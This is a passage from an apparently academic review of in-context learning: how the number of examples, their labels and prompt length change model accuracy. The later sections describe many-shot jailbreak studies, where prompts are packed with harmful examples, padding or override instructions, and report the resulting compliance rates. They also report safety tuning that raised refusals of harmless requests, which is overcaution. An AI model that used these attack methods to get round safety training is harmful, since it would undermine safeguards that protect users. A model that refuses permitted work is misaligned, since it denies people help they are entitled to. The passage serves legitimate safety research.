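Lin and Lee prove that early ascent must occur when the clusters are tight enough and the rule that the examples misleadingly suggest gives a larger error than a prompt with no examples. This is consistent with the finding that the simpler law can never make the demonstrated answer less likely. That law treats each example as a single unit and predicts more examples of the same kind. In Lin and Lee's setting, the model predicts only the label but also draws conclusions from the inputs, and the inputs and labels can support different conclusions.

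Their language model example is a prompt that gives the English question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, then asks for a translation of the same question about a banana. The question led GPT-3.5 to answer in Korean that bananas are yellow instead of translating it. Similarly, GPT-3 continued a story instead of translating when Reynolds and McDonell gave it one French sentence with its translation.

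They also cite GPT-3's scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a missing word in a passage, which fell from 76.2% with no examples to 72.5% with one, then rose to 86.4% with several. Retrieval of a wrong skill would explain the drop, but so would Xie and colleagues' suggestion that the unfamiliar layout of a few-shot prompt interferes with the model's predictions at first. The scores alone can't separate these explanations, but varying the inputs while keeping the layout fixed would, because only Lin and Lee's explanation depends on what the inputs resemble.

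*How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The mix of labels the models predicted was closer to the true mix with no examples than with any single example. This may have a simpler cause, since a single example shows only one label and may just make the model favour or avoid it.

### Tests with slightly wrong sums

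Lin and Lee tested bounded efficacy on GPT-4 with sums of two-digit numbers. They replaced the plus sign with (?) and made every answer in the examples one too high, as in 73 (?) 80 = 154. They measured the error rate against both ordinary addition and the demonstrated rule, which shows how often GPT-4's answers matched each.

| Examples | Ordinary sum | Sum plus one | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
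| 0 | 25.0% | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% | 34.5% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% | 29.8% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% | 3.7% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% | 1.9% |

With one or two examples, GPT-4 mostly added the numbers correctly, ignoring the extra 1. By eight examples, it had largely adopted the demonstrated rule. In a poster on the same work, Lin and Lee show that an older model, GPT-3.5, made the same change more slowly. With three examples, it gave the ordinary sum a probability of 93% and the demonstrated answer 0.6%. With 33 examples, the figures were 12% and 66%.

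The second half of the GPT-4 curve is good evidence that the model learned the rule from its prompt, but the first half is weaker evidence of retrieval. With no examples, the prompt still announced them, and GPT-4 asked for the missing information in three of the four replies that Lin and Lee print. The first example therefore gave the model something to work from, as well as pointing it to addition.

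These results don't require shifting clusters either, because a model choosing between discrete rules could produce the same table. The first examples would rule out everything but addition and similar rules, and later ones would rule out ordinary addition. In the worked case, the estimate passes through every value between 0.65 and 0.27, but GPT-4 can't give an answer halfway between a sum and the next whole number.

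### Random labels

The theory also bears on a 2022 finding by Min and colleagues that models did almost as well when the labels in their examples were random as when they were correct. Many researchers took this to mean that examples only cue a task the model can already do. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) still uses the resulting distinction between recognising a task, which doesn't need correct labels, and learning a new mapping from inputs to labels, which does.

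Min and colleagues had tried 1 to 32 examples, which Lin and Lee argued was too few. Random labels leave the inputs intact, and the inputs alone may let a model retrieve the right task. With enough examples, though, the model should begin to learn that the labels don't depend on the inputs. Lin and Lee extended the experiment to 128 examples on five classification datasets, covering paraphrase, hate speech, the sentiment of poems and two kinds of logical relation between sentences. The models were Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4.

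As predicted, errors with random labels fell and then rose. The rise began with far fewer examples than it did with true labels, so prompt length can't be the main cause of the rise. Lin and Lee published these results only as graphs, and the two Llama models had context windows of just 4,096 tokens.

Labels can also affect a model's probabilities before they change its accuracy. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that randomising the examples' labels lowered the probability that Llama 2 70B gave to correct labels on a variety of tasks. The model therefore used the labels, even where its most likely answer might have stayed the same.

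### Consistently false labels

A model can learn nothing from random labels except that they are random. Flipped labels, such as "negative" on every favourable film review, follow a definite rule that conflicts with what the words mean. If the first few examples select a skill the model already has and further examples teach it a new pattern, a few flipped examples should still help on a task the model has trouble recognising, and many should eventually reverse its answers.

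Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, found both signs in tests of eight models with up to 12 billion parameters. When Llama 3.1 8B judged whether two questions from Quora meant the same thing, its accuracy was 40.6% with no examples, 78.4% with eight correct examples and 71.6% with eight with flipped labels. The flipped examples raised accuracy almost as much as the correct ones, which is hard to explain unless they helped the model recognise the task or the form of the answer.

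On film reviews, where the same model started at 90.4%, eight flipped examples cut its accuracy to 47.4%. One example had lowered it by only 5 to 10 points. Krishna Kumar concludes that prompts can't override the learned meanings of labels in models of this size. The main evidence is an "override rate" of zero, but this rate counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which no answer can do. Judging by accuracy, the model was about halfway between following the true labels and following the flipped ones after eight examples.

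More examples can complete the change, as they did for a model of the same size in Bigelow and colleagues' test with flipped sentiment labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model it tested learned flipped labels on tasks that involve understanding a text. Some of those models were built on a design other than the transformer, which most language models use.

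Labels can override what a model already knows with far fewer examples when they are all the same. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models short descriptions to classify, such as "barks, fetches sticks", with "dog" or "cat" as the answer. With four examples of each label, the models classified 51% to 86% of the dogs correctly. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", this fell to 12% or less. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, still got 42% of the dogs right when seven of the eight examples were labelled "cat", but none when all eight were.

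Liu then labelled the examples with five nonsense words. Four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that this contradicts Bayesian accounts, since a Bayesian learner should treat varied nonsense as uninformative. The objection isn't decisive, because eight answers in a row from a list of odd words are evidence that the ninth will come from that list too, even if they don't indicate which word it will be. The experiment does show that the number of examples can't by itself determine whether retrieval or learning dominates, since eight random labels barely affect a model while eight identical ones can override what it knows.

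Liu's study of Llama-3.2-1B suggests that retrieval and learning can both happen during a single answer. Liu read provisional answers from the model's successive layers. In the middle layers, the correct animal was nearly always ahead, even when every example said "cat", but the upper layers then replaced it. So the model had retrieved the right answer before the examples overrode it. Lin and Lee's theory doesn't cover this earlier step because it describes only the final output.

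### Can correct examples do lasting harm?

If the labels are correct, the theory allows error to rise early, as the first examples are added, but not late. Lin and Lee prove that the error eventually shrinks at least as fast as one over the square of the number of examples. The theory fits Ou and colleagues' result on school word problems, where Qwen2.5-7B's score fell before it rose, but not over-prompting, where scores rise before they fall.

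The theory could still describe over-prompting if examples that look correct are biased in some other way. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, deliberately created such a bias by attaching a meaningless sentence to examples with one label, while keeping every label correct. When the sentence then appeared in film reviews whose correct label was the other one, the accuracy of OPT-13B, the largest model in the study, fell 34 points from 96%. Larger models tended to be affected more, and marking one example in eight was enough to lower accuracy.

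But this doesn't explain most of the declines on ordinary tests. Tang, Kong and colleagues found that accuracy changed by only a few points when the test reviews lacked the added sentence. A chance pattern in randomly chosen examples should also fade as more are added, because they are less likely to all share it. Yet code translation got worse when Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues added hundreds of random examples.

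A bias that runs through the whole collection would not fade. Solutions can all be correct and still have a style that the model handles badly. The first examples would retrieve the model's own skill, and hundreds more would pull it towards that style. Chung and colleagues' results on number theory fit this, since Qwen3-8B's performance declined more when the examples were a stronger model's solutions than when they were its own. The same effect could explain why Gemini's translated programs came to look more like the expected ones yet compiled less often. But this explanation is an addition to Lin and Lee's theory, which has no term for a model that learns the right rule and carries it out badly.

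Correct examples can also lower performance from the start. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, had models sort political texts into as many as 49 categories. Examples similar to the new text generally helped, raising Mistral-7B's weighted F1 on reports of political violence from 0.55 to 0.77. Randomly chosen examples lowered the score in all 12 comparisons. With 49 categories, eight random examples leave at least 41 categories without an example. If models treat the labels in the prompt as a list of the possible answers, as Liu proposes, they will tend to neglect the rest. Adding examples should fix this by covering more categories, so this problem could explain losses with few examples but not losses with many.

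Mishra and colleagues' results also raise the possibility that neither retrieval nor learning explains why examples help. On the two tasks with large gains, a simple vote among the labels of the most similar examples achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement without a language model. A model could therefore get most of the benefit by finding a close match in the prompt and copying its label. Bertsch and colleagues similarly concluded that the gains from much longer prompts did not come from encoding many examples together. If models do rely on close matches, performance may rise with more examples because the prompt is more likely to contain a useful match, rather than because the model has fitted a pattern to all the examples.

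### A few strong examples

In *From Few to Many*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence that some correct examples are unnecessary. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro solve reasoning problems with known answers and kept the solutions that reached the right answer. They then tested many random subsets of these examples to estimate how much each one contributed to the score.

On a task about ambiguous pronouns, fewer than 20 of the best examples worked almost as well as all 42. On a task about identifying shapes, the ten best examples worked at least as well as the 30 worst. Performance on the shapes task seemed to rise almost steadily when examples were added at random, but when the best were added first, it peaked early and then declined. Performance can therefore rise as random examples are added even though the weaker ones do harm.

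Wan and colleagues then used the best examples as a prompt for writing new solutions to the whole collection. They alternated between selecting examples and rewriting them, and measured average accuracy on 16 tasks.

| Examples in the prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 75, including solutions with wrong answers | 74.1% |
| Only solutions with right answers | 79.6% |
| A selection of these | 82.1% |
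| New solutions, written with that selection as the prompt | 84.6% |
| A selection of the new solutions | 85.8% |
| Solutions rewritten a second time | 87.1% |

Selection made the greatest difference on a task about tracking objects as people swap them. Accuracy was 62.3% with all the solutions that had reached the right answer and 95.8% with a selection of them.

These results don't directly support Lin and Lee's theory, although a model that only has to retrieve a skill should need few examples. In their theory, the examples in a prompt are random draws from one rule and none is intrinsically bad, so a further correct example can't do lasting harm, as the weaker ones did for Wan and colleagues. The theory and the results can be reconciled if some solutions reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, which would make them equivalent to biased labels. The gains from rewriting are consistent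 with this explanation, because only the reasoning changed while the problems and answers stayed the same. These gains also show that large numbers of examples, at least up to 75, are not harmful in themselves.

But choosing the best of many subsets of examples is itself an advantage. Wan and colleagues tried 32 subsets in each round and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the training problems. This method finds a prompt that works without showing whether its examples retrieve a skill or teach one.

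### Harmful examples as biased labels

Like biased labels, examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests show a clear rule, but not the one the developer wants. Zaremba and colleagues' mathematics tests connect the two cases, because attacks made up of false answers to harmless problems also worked better when they were longer.

Bounded efficacy fits the broad shape of the safety curves, since Claude 2.0 kept refusing when the prompt contained a few harmful examples and often complied when it contained many. The theory also predicts that the first harmful examples should strengthen the model's usual behaviour by helping it recognise the situation. There is no sign of this, but a model that already refuses nearly every request can hardly refuse more often.

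The theory is less clear about whether the harmful behaviour is retrieved from pre-training or learned from the prompt. Pre-training text includes plenty of villains, so the examples may lead the model to select one of those characters. Anil and colleagues' finding that varied examples transfer to topics they don't cover supports this. The slow rise in harmful behaviour over hundreds of examples looks more like learning. The 1 + *n*/*n*₀ in Anil and colleagues' adjusted power law also resembles the 1 + *n*·δ that governs shifting, with the same flat start.

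The worked case suggests why it may not matter which of the two is blocked by safety training. The evidence for a cluster levels off at log odds of 8, or about 3,000 to 1. If training set the prior odds against a harmful cluster higher than that, no number of examples could make it the more probable one. But the favoured cluster would still shift all the way to whatever the examples show. To stop that, training would have to make the cluster tighter, which would reduce δ and slow the shift, or teach the model to ignore such examples, as Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning appeared to do.

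Lin and Lee did not test harmful behaviour, and the peak in harmful answers that *PANDAS* reports goes against this extension of their theory. Under the extension, once a model has begun to learn a consistent rule, more examples should only bring its answers closer to that rule, whether or not the rule is harmful.

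## The view that long prompts themselves degrade the model

Each example added to a prompt also makes it longer, so most measurements of how performance changes with the number of examples also reflect prompt length. Long prompts may weaken a model whatever they contain, even if the examples themselves do little harm. A weakened model would make more mistakes on harmless tasks. It might also refuse harmful requests less reliably, because its ability to recognize them could weaken too.

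Under this view, both harms have the same cause, and hundreds of correct examples can lower a score, which the simple evidence law rules out. The view is easy to test because it predicts that irrelevant or meaningless text should do as much damage as examples of the same length.

### How length could do damage

One possible mechanism is that attention spreads too thinly. For each new token, a transformer gives every earlier token a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Adding text therefore takes weight away from what was already there. Suppose that one token carries the fact the model needs, and that its score is higher than that of each of *m* filler tokens by Δ. Its weight is

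weight = 1 / (1 + *m*·e^(−Δ))

If Δ is 8, the token gets 75% of the attention among 1,000 filler tokens, 23% among 10,000 and 3% among 100,000. A model that separates relevant from irrelevant text more sharply has a larger Δ, and if Δ is 12, the token still gets 62% among 100,000. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* gives a similar limit on the disturbance from padding, but warns that many tokens can still matter together, even if each gets very little attention.

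An example's position in the prompt may matter too. As Du, Tian and colleagues note in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), models find material more easily at the beginning and end of a prompt than in the middle. As examples accumulate, more of them end up in the middle. This could explain why scores level off, but it explains less well why they would fall. If a model used only the first few and last few examples, it should still perform about as well with 600 examples as with ten.

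A third possibility is that long prompts differ from the model's training data. If most of the training texts were short, the model had little training in connecting tokens tens of thousands of positions apart. The content may differ too, since few documents consist of hundreds of questions and answers in a row, and each added example makes the prompt more unusual.

### When a second example already hurts

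Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, give a small-scale example of unfamiliar prompts harming performance. They trained small transformers on chains of letters with numerical values, such as a chain in which B is always A plus 1 and C is always B plus 2. The training texts contained only short pieces of each chain, mixed with irrelevant letters. They then tested whether the models could write out a whole chain from its first value.

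With no examples, the models could calculate each letter's value almost perfectly but couldn't identify which letter came next, so they rarely completed a chain. One worked example showed them the order, and accuracy rose sharply. In several versions of the task, accuracy then fell from the second example on.

Yin and Wang think that one example already contains all the information the model needs, and that each further example makes the prompt less like the training texts, which never contained a complete chain. To check this, they gave the same models shorter chains. When the chains were about as long as the pieces in training, accuracy did not fall as they added examples. The fall became clearer as the chains got longer.

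This suggests how a redundant example could be harmful rather than just useless. It is weaker evidence that length itself is harmful, because the training texts also contained several examples in a row, and the test differed from them in having complete chains. Longer chains are also harder, and the experiment can't fully separate the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity. Most of the models had only three layers, and the results were less stable for larger models of up to 774 million parameters.

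### Attacks with harmless and meaningless text

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that length is also the main factor in many-shot jailbreaking. They tested open-weight Llama and Qwen models from 2024 on prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens. Some contained harmful examples, while others contained harmless questions and answers, essays or Latin-like dummy text. Most also had an adversarial instruction meant to override the model's safety rules. Each prompt ended with one of 50 harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged whether the model complied.

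When harmful examples filled the whole 128,000 tokens, two of the six main models complied with most requests, and the other four complied with 0% to 14%. The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, for the first two.

| Text filling about 128,000 tokens | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Varied harmful examples | 85 | 87 |
| Half harmful, half harmless examples | 68 | 50 |
| Varied harmless examples | 33 | 71 |
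| One harmful example, repeated | 79 | 4 |
| One harmless example, repeated | 85 | 8 |
| Meaningless examples | 76 | 10 |
| Essays | 15 | 68 |
| Meaningless prose | 95 | 18 |

Harmful examples were not necessary to raise compliance. Llama 3.1 70B complied slightly more often after meaningless prose than after harmful examples, and Qwen2.5-7B complied with most requests after essays. But length alone was not sufficient, since the prompts in every row of the table are about the same length and the results range from 4% to 95%. The effect of each kind of text also depended on the model. Essays had little effect on Llama, and meaningless prose had little effect on Qwen.

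Gemini 1.5 Pro, the one commercial model tested, fits the length view even less well. It complied with 16% of requests when the prompt contained no essays and with less than 1% at the longest length tested. When the prompt contained harmful examples, it complied with between 20% and 46% of requests, with no overall rise after the first few examples.

#### A rise, a fall and another rise

On several models, attack success rose, fell and rose again as the prompt grew. For Llama 3.1 70B, it went from 3% with no examples to 49% with two harmful ones, dropped to zero with 16 and reached 85% with 512. The first peak appeared only when the adversarial instruction was present. With an ordinary instruction to be helpful, success stayed at 6% or below up to 256 examples, then jumped to 78% with 512.

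Length can't explain the first rise, because two examples took up only about 500 tokens. A single harmless example of about 250 tokens had an even larger effect, raising Llama 3.1 70B's compliance from 3% to 83%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the examples give the model a tendency to respond whatever the topic. That explanation is closer to the evidence view, because it depends on the examples showing an assistant that answers every question.

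The fall may have happened because the adversarial instruction lost influence as more text followed it. If so, the added text made the model safer up to a point by weakening the attack. The last rise is the change most likely to be an effect of length, since it appeared with both instructions and with very different kinds of text. But it came abruptly between about 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, close to the limit of the model's context window. A failure near that limit would not explain why Claude 2.0 became steadily more compliant over much shorter prompts.

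Safety training may explain why harmless text sometimes worked better than harmful examples. Before instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B complied more after harmful examples than after harmless ones, but tuning reversed the order. Meta had trained the released models to resist many-shot attacks, so they may have learned to respond cautiously to harmful examples in particular.

The measured rates are also imprecise. With 50 requests, a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Kim and colleagues repeated each test five times but changed only the order of the examples, so the repeats give little evidence of how the models would handle other requests. None of the models is recent, and the study did not examine their internal workings, so it cannot show why length mattered.

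#### Does the topic matter?

Kim and colleagues found that varied harmful examples had no consistent advantage over examples from a single topic. This seems to contradict Anil and colleagues, whose attack failed when they asked for deceptive content after giving the model examples only from the discrimination category.

The two tests measured different things, however. Anil and colleagues deliberately requested something the examples did not cover, while Kim and colleagues used the same 50 requests for every topic. Averaging over those requests can hide failures on particular combinations of topic and request. The adversarial instruction may also have had some of the same effect as the varied examples in the earlier study, by telling the model that anything was allowed.

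Kim and colleagues also point out that they took their examples from public collections, whereas Anil and colleagues generated theirs with a model that had no safety training. Variety might matter more when the examples are unlike anything the tested model has seen.

Topic still mattered in the newer results. When examples on a single topic filled Llama 3.1 70B's window, the success rate ranged from 43% for discrimination to 100% for criminal activity, compared with 85% for a mixture of topics. Discrimination material had also failed to transfer in the earlier study, though the overlap could be a coincidence.

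### Padding harmless tasks

The evidence that length can harm task performance is stronger. Du and colleagues split ordinary problems into the question and the facts needed to answer it. They put the facts at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text in between. They separately asked the models to recite the problem word for word, to check that the models could still retrieve the facts.

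Adding 30,000 tokens of essays to the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, from 63% to 39%, even though the model recited 97% of the problems exactly both with and without the essays. Across the four tasks, Llama lost 12 to 85 points and Mistral-7B lost 20 to 66.

Despite the paper's title, retrieval was imperfect on some tasks. On school word problems, Llama's exact recitation fell by 10 points and its accuracy by 12, so failure to retrieve the facts could account for much of the drop in accuracy. But exact recitation is a strict test, because a model that gets one word wrong may still have all the facts it needs.

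Du and colleagues then made the filler less distracting, first by replacing the essays with blank spaces and then by blocking the model from attending to the filler at all. The table shows the percentage of problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved with 30,000 tokens of each kind of filler.

| Task | No filler | Essays | Spaces | Blocked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers from a list | 96.0 | 11.0 | 48.0 | 47.0 |
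| School word problems | 87.8 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 66.5 |
| MMLU | 63.2 | 39.0 | 43.0 | 41.7 |

The last column helps distinguish between the proposed mechanisms. Blocked filler receives no attention, so it can't dilute attention to the facts. The facts were at the beginning of the prompt, so the model can't have lost them in the middle. Only the distance between the facts and the question changed from the short prompt, so the most likely cause is that such distances were rare in the model's training data.

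The distance between the facts and the question doesn't fully explain the drop either, so more than one mechanism seems to be involved. When Du and colleagues put the facts right next to the question and the spaces before both, Llama still lost between 7 and 20 points.

They also found a partial remedy, which was to ask the model to recite the relevant facts and then give it the question in a new prompt containing only what it had recited. When the original prompt included about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral-7B's score on school word problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. The facts were the same, so the improvement came from removing the surrounding text.

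Larger commercial models lost much less. With 30,000 spaces in the prompt, GPT-4o still solved all the addition problems and lost one point on MMLU and seven on school word problems. Gemini 2.0 gained six points on the word problems. Du and colleagues ran each experiment once, so small changes may be due to chance. But Gemini's code translation also declined by about a few points as the prompts grew to over half a million tokens, so length alone could plausibly have caused that decline.

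#### Shorter reasoning

Added text still affects newer models, partly because it changes how much they reason. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that a few hundred tokens of distraction can shorten the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B by 18%, and longer prompts shorten it by half. Earlier turns of a conversation also shorten reasoning. In repeated tests on 30 olympiad-level mathematics problems, most of the lost accuracy was on problems of medium and high difficulty.

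However, shorter reasoning does not always mean worse performance. In Chung and colleagues' tests, more geometry examples made Qwen3-14B reason less but score higher. Relevant examples may let a model skip steps it would otherwise need, while irrelevant text only makes it stop sooner.

The same effect could also weaken safety. Zaremba and colleagues found that longer reasoning protected OpenAI's models against long attacks in mathematics. If a long prompt makes a model reason less, it may remove some of that protection, though neither study tested this.

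### Refusal in long contexts

Long-context safety benchmarks show large drops in safe behaviour, but most change more than the context length. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 1,543 risky instructions, each paired with web documents on a related topic. The documents averaged 5,424 words. The table shows the percentage of cases that each of several models handled safely.

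| Model | Instruction alone | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.2 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2 | 13.4 |

These gaps overstate the effect of the documents because the long cases were scored more strictly. Lu and colleagues tested each long case twice, once with the instruction before the documents and once with it after, and counted the case as safe only if both answers were safe. Each short case needed just one safe answer. If Llama 3.1 8B had an independent 74% chance of answering safely each time, it would pass both tests in 55% of cases. The stricter rule can therefore explain part of its fall to 13%, but far from all of it.

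Lu and colleagues separated content from length by giving four models the same instructions with relevant documents, irrelevant documents or random words, all of the same length. Relevant documents led to the least safe answers. They then varied the length, adding the most relevant paragraphs first. The Llama models kept getting less safe as the text grew. GPT-4o and its smaller version became much less safe with the first 500 words, but more text made little difference. For these two models, relevant content seems to have mattered more than length.

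A relevant document can make an answer more dangerous by supplying harmful details. This is a different problem from a model losing its ability to refuse, but the benchmark's overall scores combine the two.

Training can also reduce the weakness. A separate project, also called *LongSafety* (2024), tested models on ten tasks with up to 32,000 tokens. After fine-tuning on examples of safe behaviour in long contexts, open-weight models matched or beat commercial ones. If long prompts caused the weakness through a fixed limit in the models' design, this training should not have helped so much.

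*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) gives a more direct example of models still refusing harmful requests in long prompts. Two safety-tuned versions of a small reasoning model behaved safely every time a harmful request appeared openly in the context. They were less reliable when they had to piece the request together from fragments. But the tuning also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1.6% to 41.2% in one version and 36.4% in the other.

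#### Opposite changes in refusal

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) found that refusal rates rose in some cases and fell in others as prompts grew, which suggests that length does not weaken refusal in general. The study tested models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with software tools, and added up to 200,000 tokens of random text after the task.

| Model | Refusal of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
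|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | rose from about 5% to 40% | fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | fell from about 80% to between 10% and 40% | fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | changed little until near the window's limit, then rose | fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | stayed very high | stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond |

The figure for Grok 4 Fast is a range because the paper's abstract gives 10%, while its main text reports that refusals fell by half. Although the model refused less often, its performance on harmful tasks collapsed along with its performance on harmless ones, because it could no longer follow the instructions for either.

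GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals may not reflect greater caution. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them. The model refused less at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, but its performance was still getting worse, so refusal and performance responded differently to length even within one model.

GPT-4.1-nano did best when the filler was coherent stories, worse when it was random tokens, and worst when it was descriptions of other tasks. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast lost performance more slowly when the filler came before the task than when it came after. Examples in a many-shot prompt normally come before the question, so these results probably overstate the harm from a many-shot prompt of the same length.

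#### Long conversations

More recent models also become less safe over long conversations. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), an automated user kept pressing models that had initially refused harmful requests. The share of safe answers fell from nearly 100% to about 45% by the eleventh level of the conversation. One recent model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, ended at 15%, the lowest in the study.

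The user's messages generally became safer as the conversations went on, yet the assistant's answers kept getting worse, so the current message can't have been the only cause. But as the conversations grew longer, they also accumulated the assistant's concessions and unsafe answers. On the evidence view, each of those answers is another example of an assistant that complies. The study can't separate the effect of this content from the effect of length, and it does not claim that accumulated context is the sole cause.

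### Separating length from the number of examples

Researchers can separate the effect of prompt length from that of the number of examples by holding one fixed and varying the other. Kim and colleagues came closest to running both kinds of test with harmful examples. They made three sets, each with examples of a different length, so that 128, 512 or 2,048 examples filled the same 128,000 tokens. The table shows attack success on Llama 3.1 70B, in percent, with the number of examples in brackets.

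| Approximate length in tokens | Long examples | Medium examples | Short examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61 (1) | 34 (4) | 73 (16) |
| 4,000 | 8 (4) | 0 (16) | 46 (64) |
| 8,000 | 6 (8) | 2 (32) | 68 (128) |
| 32,000 | 2 (32) | 4 (128) | 23 (512) |
| 64,000 | 3 (64) | 4 (256) | 31 (1,024) |
| 128,000 | 88 (128) | 85 (512) | 80 (2,048) |

The bottom row supports the claim that length matters more than the number of examples. Increasing the number sixteenfold changed success by only eight points. On Qwen2.5-7B, success at this length even fell as the number rose, from 92% with 128 examples to 87% with 512 and 64% with 2,048.

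The rest of the table does not support the claim. At about 8,000 tokens, success was 6% with eight long examples and 68% with 128 short ones. With 128 examples, success was 68% at 8,000 tokens, 4% at 32,000 and 88% at 128,000. Length made a large difference, but it did not consistently make the model more or less safe. The comparison is imperfect, because short and long examples differ in content and in how detailed their answers are.

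*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) reports a similar test on a harmless task. Models did worse when they had to choose among 100 options, which also made the prompt longer. To test whether length was the cause, the researchers kept the options the same and added irrelevant text, bringing prompts to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens. Some models' scores barely changed, while others did much worse with certain kinds of padding, especially English text. The researchers concluded that length is not a universal bottleneck, at least at these modest lengths.

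Other comparisons keep prompt length and the number of examples roughly constant and change only the content. With thousands of Banking77 examples in the prompt, Upasani and colleagues got much lower accuracy by using the ones most similar to each question than by using a broader selection. Anil and colleagues' attack worked on deception with varied examples but not with narrow ones. If only length mattered, the choice of examples would have made no difference in either case.

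This view also does not explain why the models in Anil and colleagues' personality tests consistently adopted the behaviour that the examples showed. A model that long prompts had merely weakened should drift towards guessing. Long prompts do not always prevent a model from learning a harmless rule either, since Qwen2.5-72B still made almost no mistakes in O'Brien and colleagues' letter-based arithmetic with hundreds of examples.

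Length remains a plausible explanation for the late declines on harmless tasks, where the model does worse even though the examples are correct. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues did not test this directly on code translation. Such a test would give Gemini 1.5 Flash the 25 examples that produced its best results, plus enough irrelevant text to match the length of the prompts with 625. Length would be enough to explain the decline if the share of programs that compile fell as far as it did with 625 examples. If the share did not fall, the cause would have to be something in the additional examples.

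## The view that many reversals come from measurement

A model's score can fall as examples are added to the prompt even if its answers are as good as before. The scoring program may miss some correct answers, or a small test may produce a peak by chance. Performance can also fall on one metric while it keeps rising on another. If these effects cause most of the reversals in shot-count curves, far fewer reversals need another explanation.

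### A faulty parser

The best example for this view comes from *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026), which tested how well five models sorted 200 news items from the AG News collection into four classes: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The prompt contained a list of the classes, an instruction to give only the class name, and 0 to 8 labelled examples. The table shows the macro F1 scores.

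| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The scores for Llama 3.3 70B have been corrected. According to Dwivedi and Soni, this model often explained its choice instead of giving only the class name. Their first parser, the program that extracts the class from the reply, found no class in many of these replies.

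| Examples | Replies in which the first parser found no class | F1, first parser | F1, new parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 40.0% | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 75.0% | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 76.0% | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 0.51 | 0.78 |

With five examples, the new parser raised the score from 0.26 to 0.79. The lowest score now came at two examples instead of five, and the largest drop below the zero-shot score shrank from 54 points to 27.

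The cause of the original scoring error is less certain. As published, the first parser searches for a class name anywhere in the reply, so it should have found "World" in the long reply that Dwivedi and Soni quote as a typical failure. That reply is also longer than the 20 tokens they allowed for each answer. The new parser may make mistakes too, because it takes the first class name in a reply, even if the model mentions that class only in passing. Some of the remaining dip could therefore be a scoring error.

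Strict scoring has exaggerated other differences between prompts. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 different wordings. When they scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged whether each written answer was right, the standard deviation was half a point. Human raters mostly agreed with the judge. Hua and colleagues also found some real sensitivity to wording, since only 52% of the hardest science questions got the same verdict under all 12 wordings. They did not vary the number of examples. However, the first example in a prompt often changes the form of the answer, so strict scoring could easily exaggerate its effect.

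Format errors can also increase in much longer prompts. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (Honda, Murakami and Zhang, 2025) found that GPT-4.1 scored lower on two mathematics tests and a science test with hundreds of worked examples than with a few. Honda and colleagues attribute part of the decline to an increase in answers in the wrong format.

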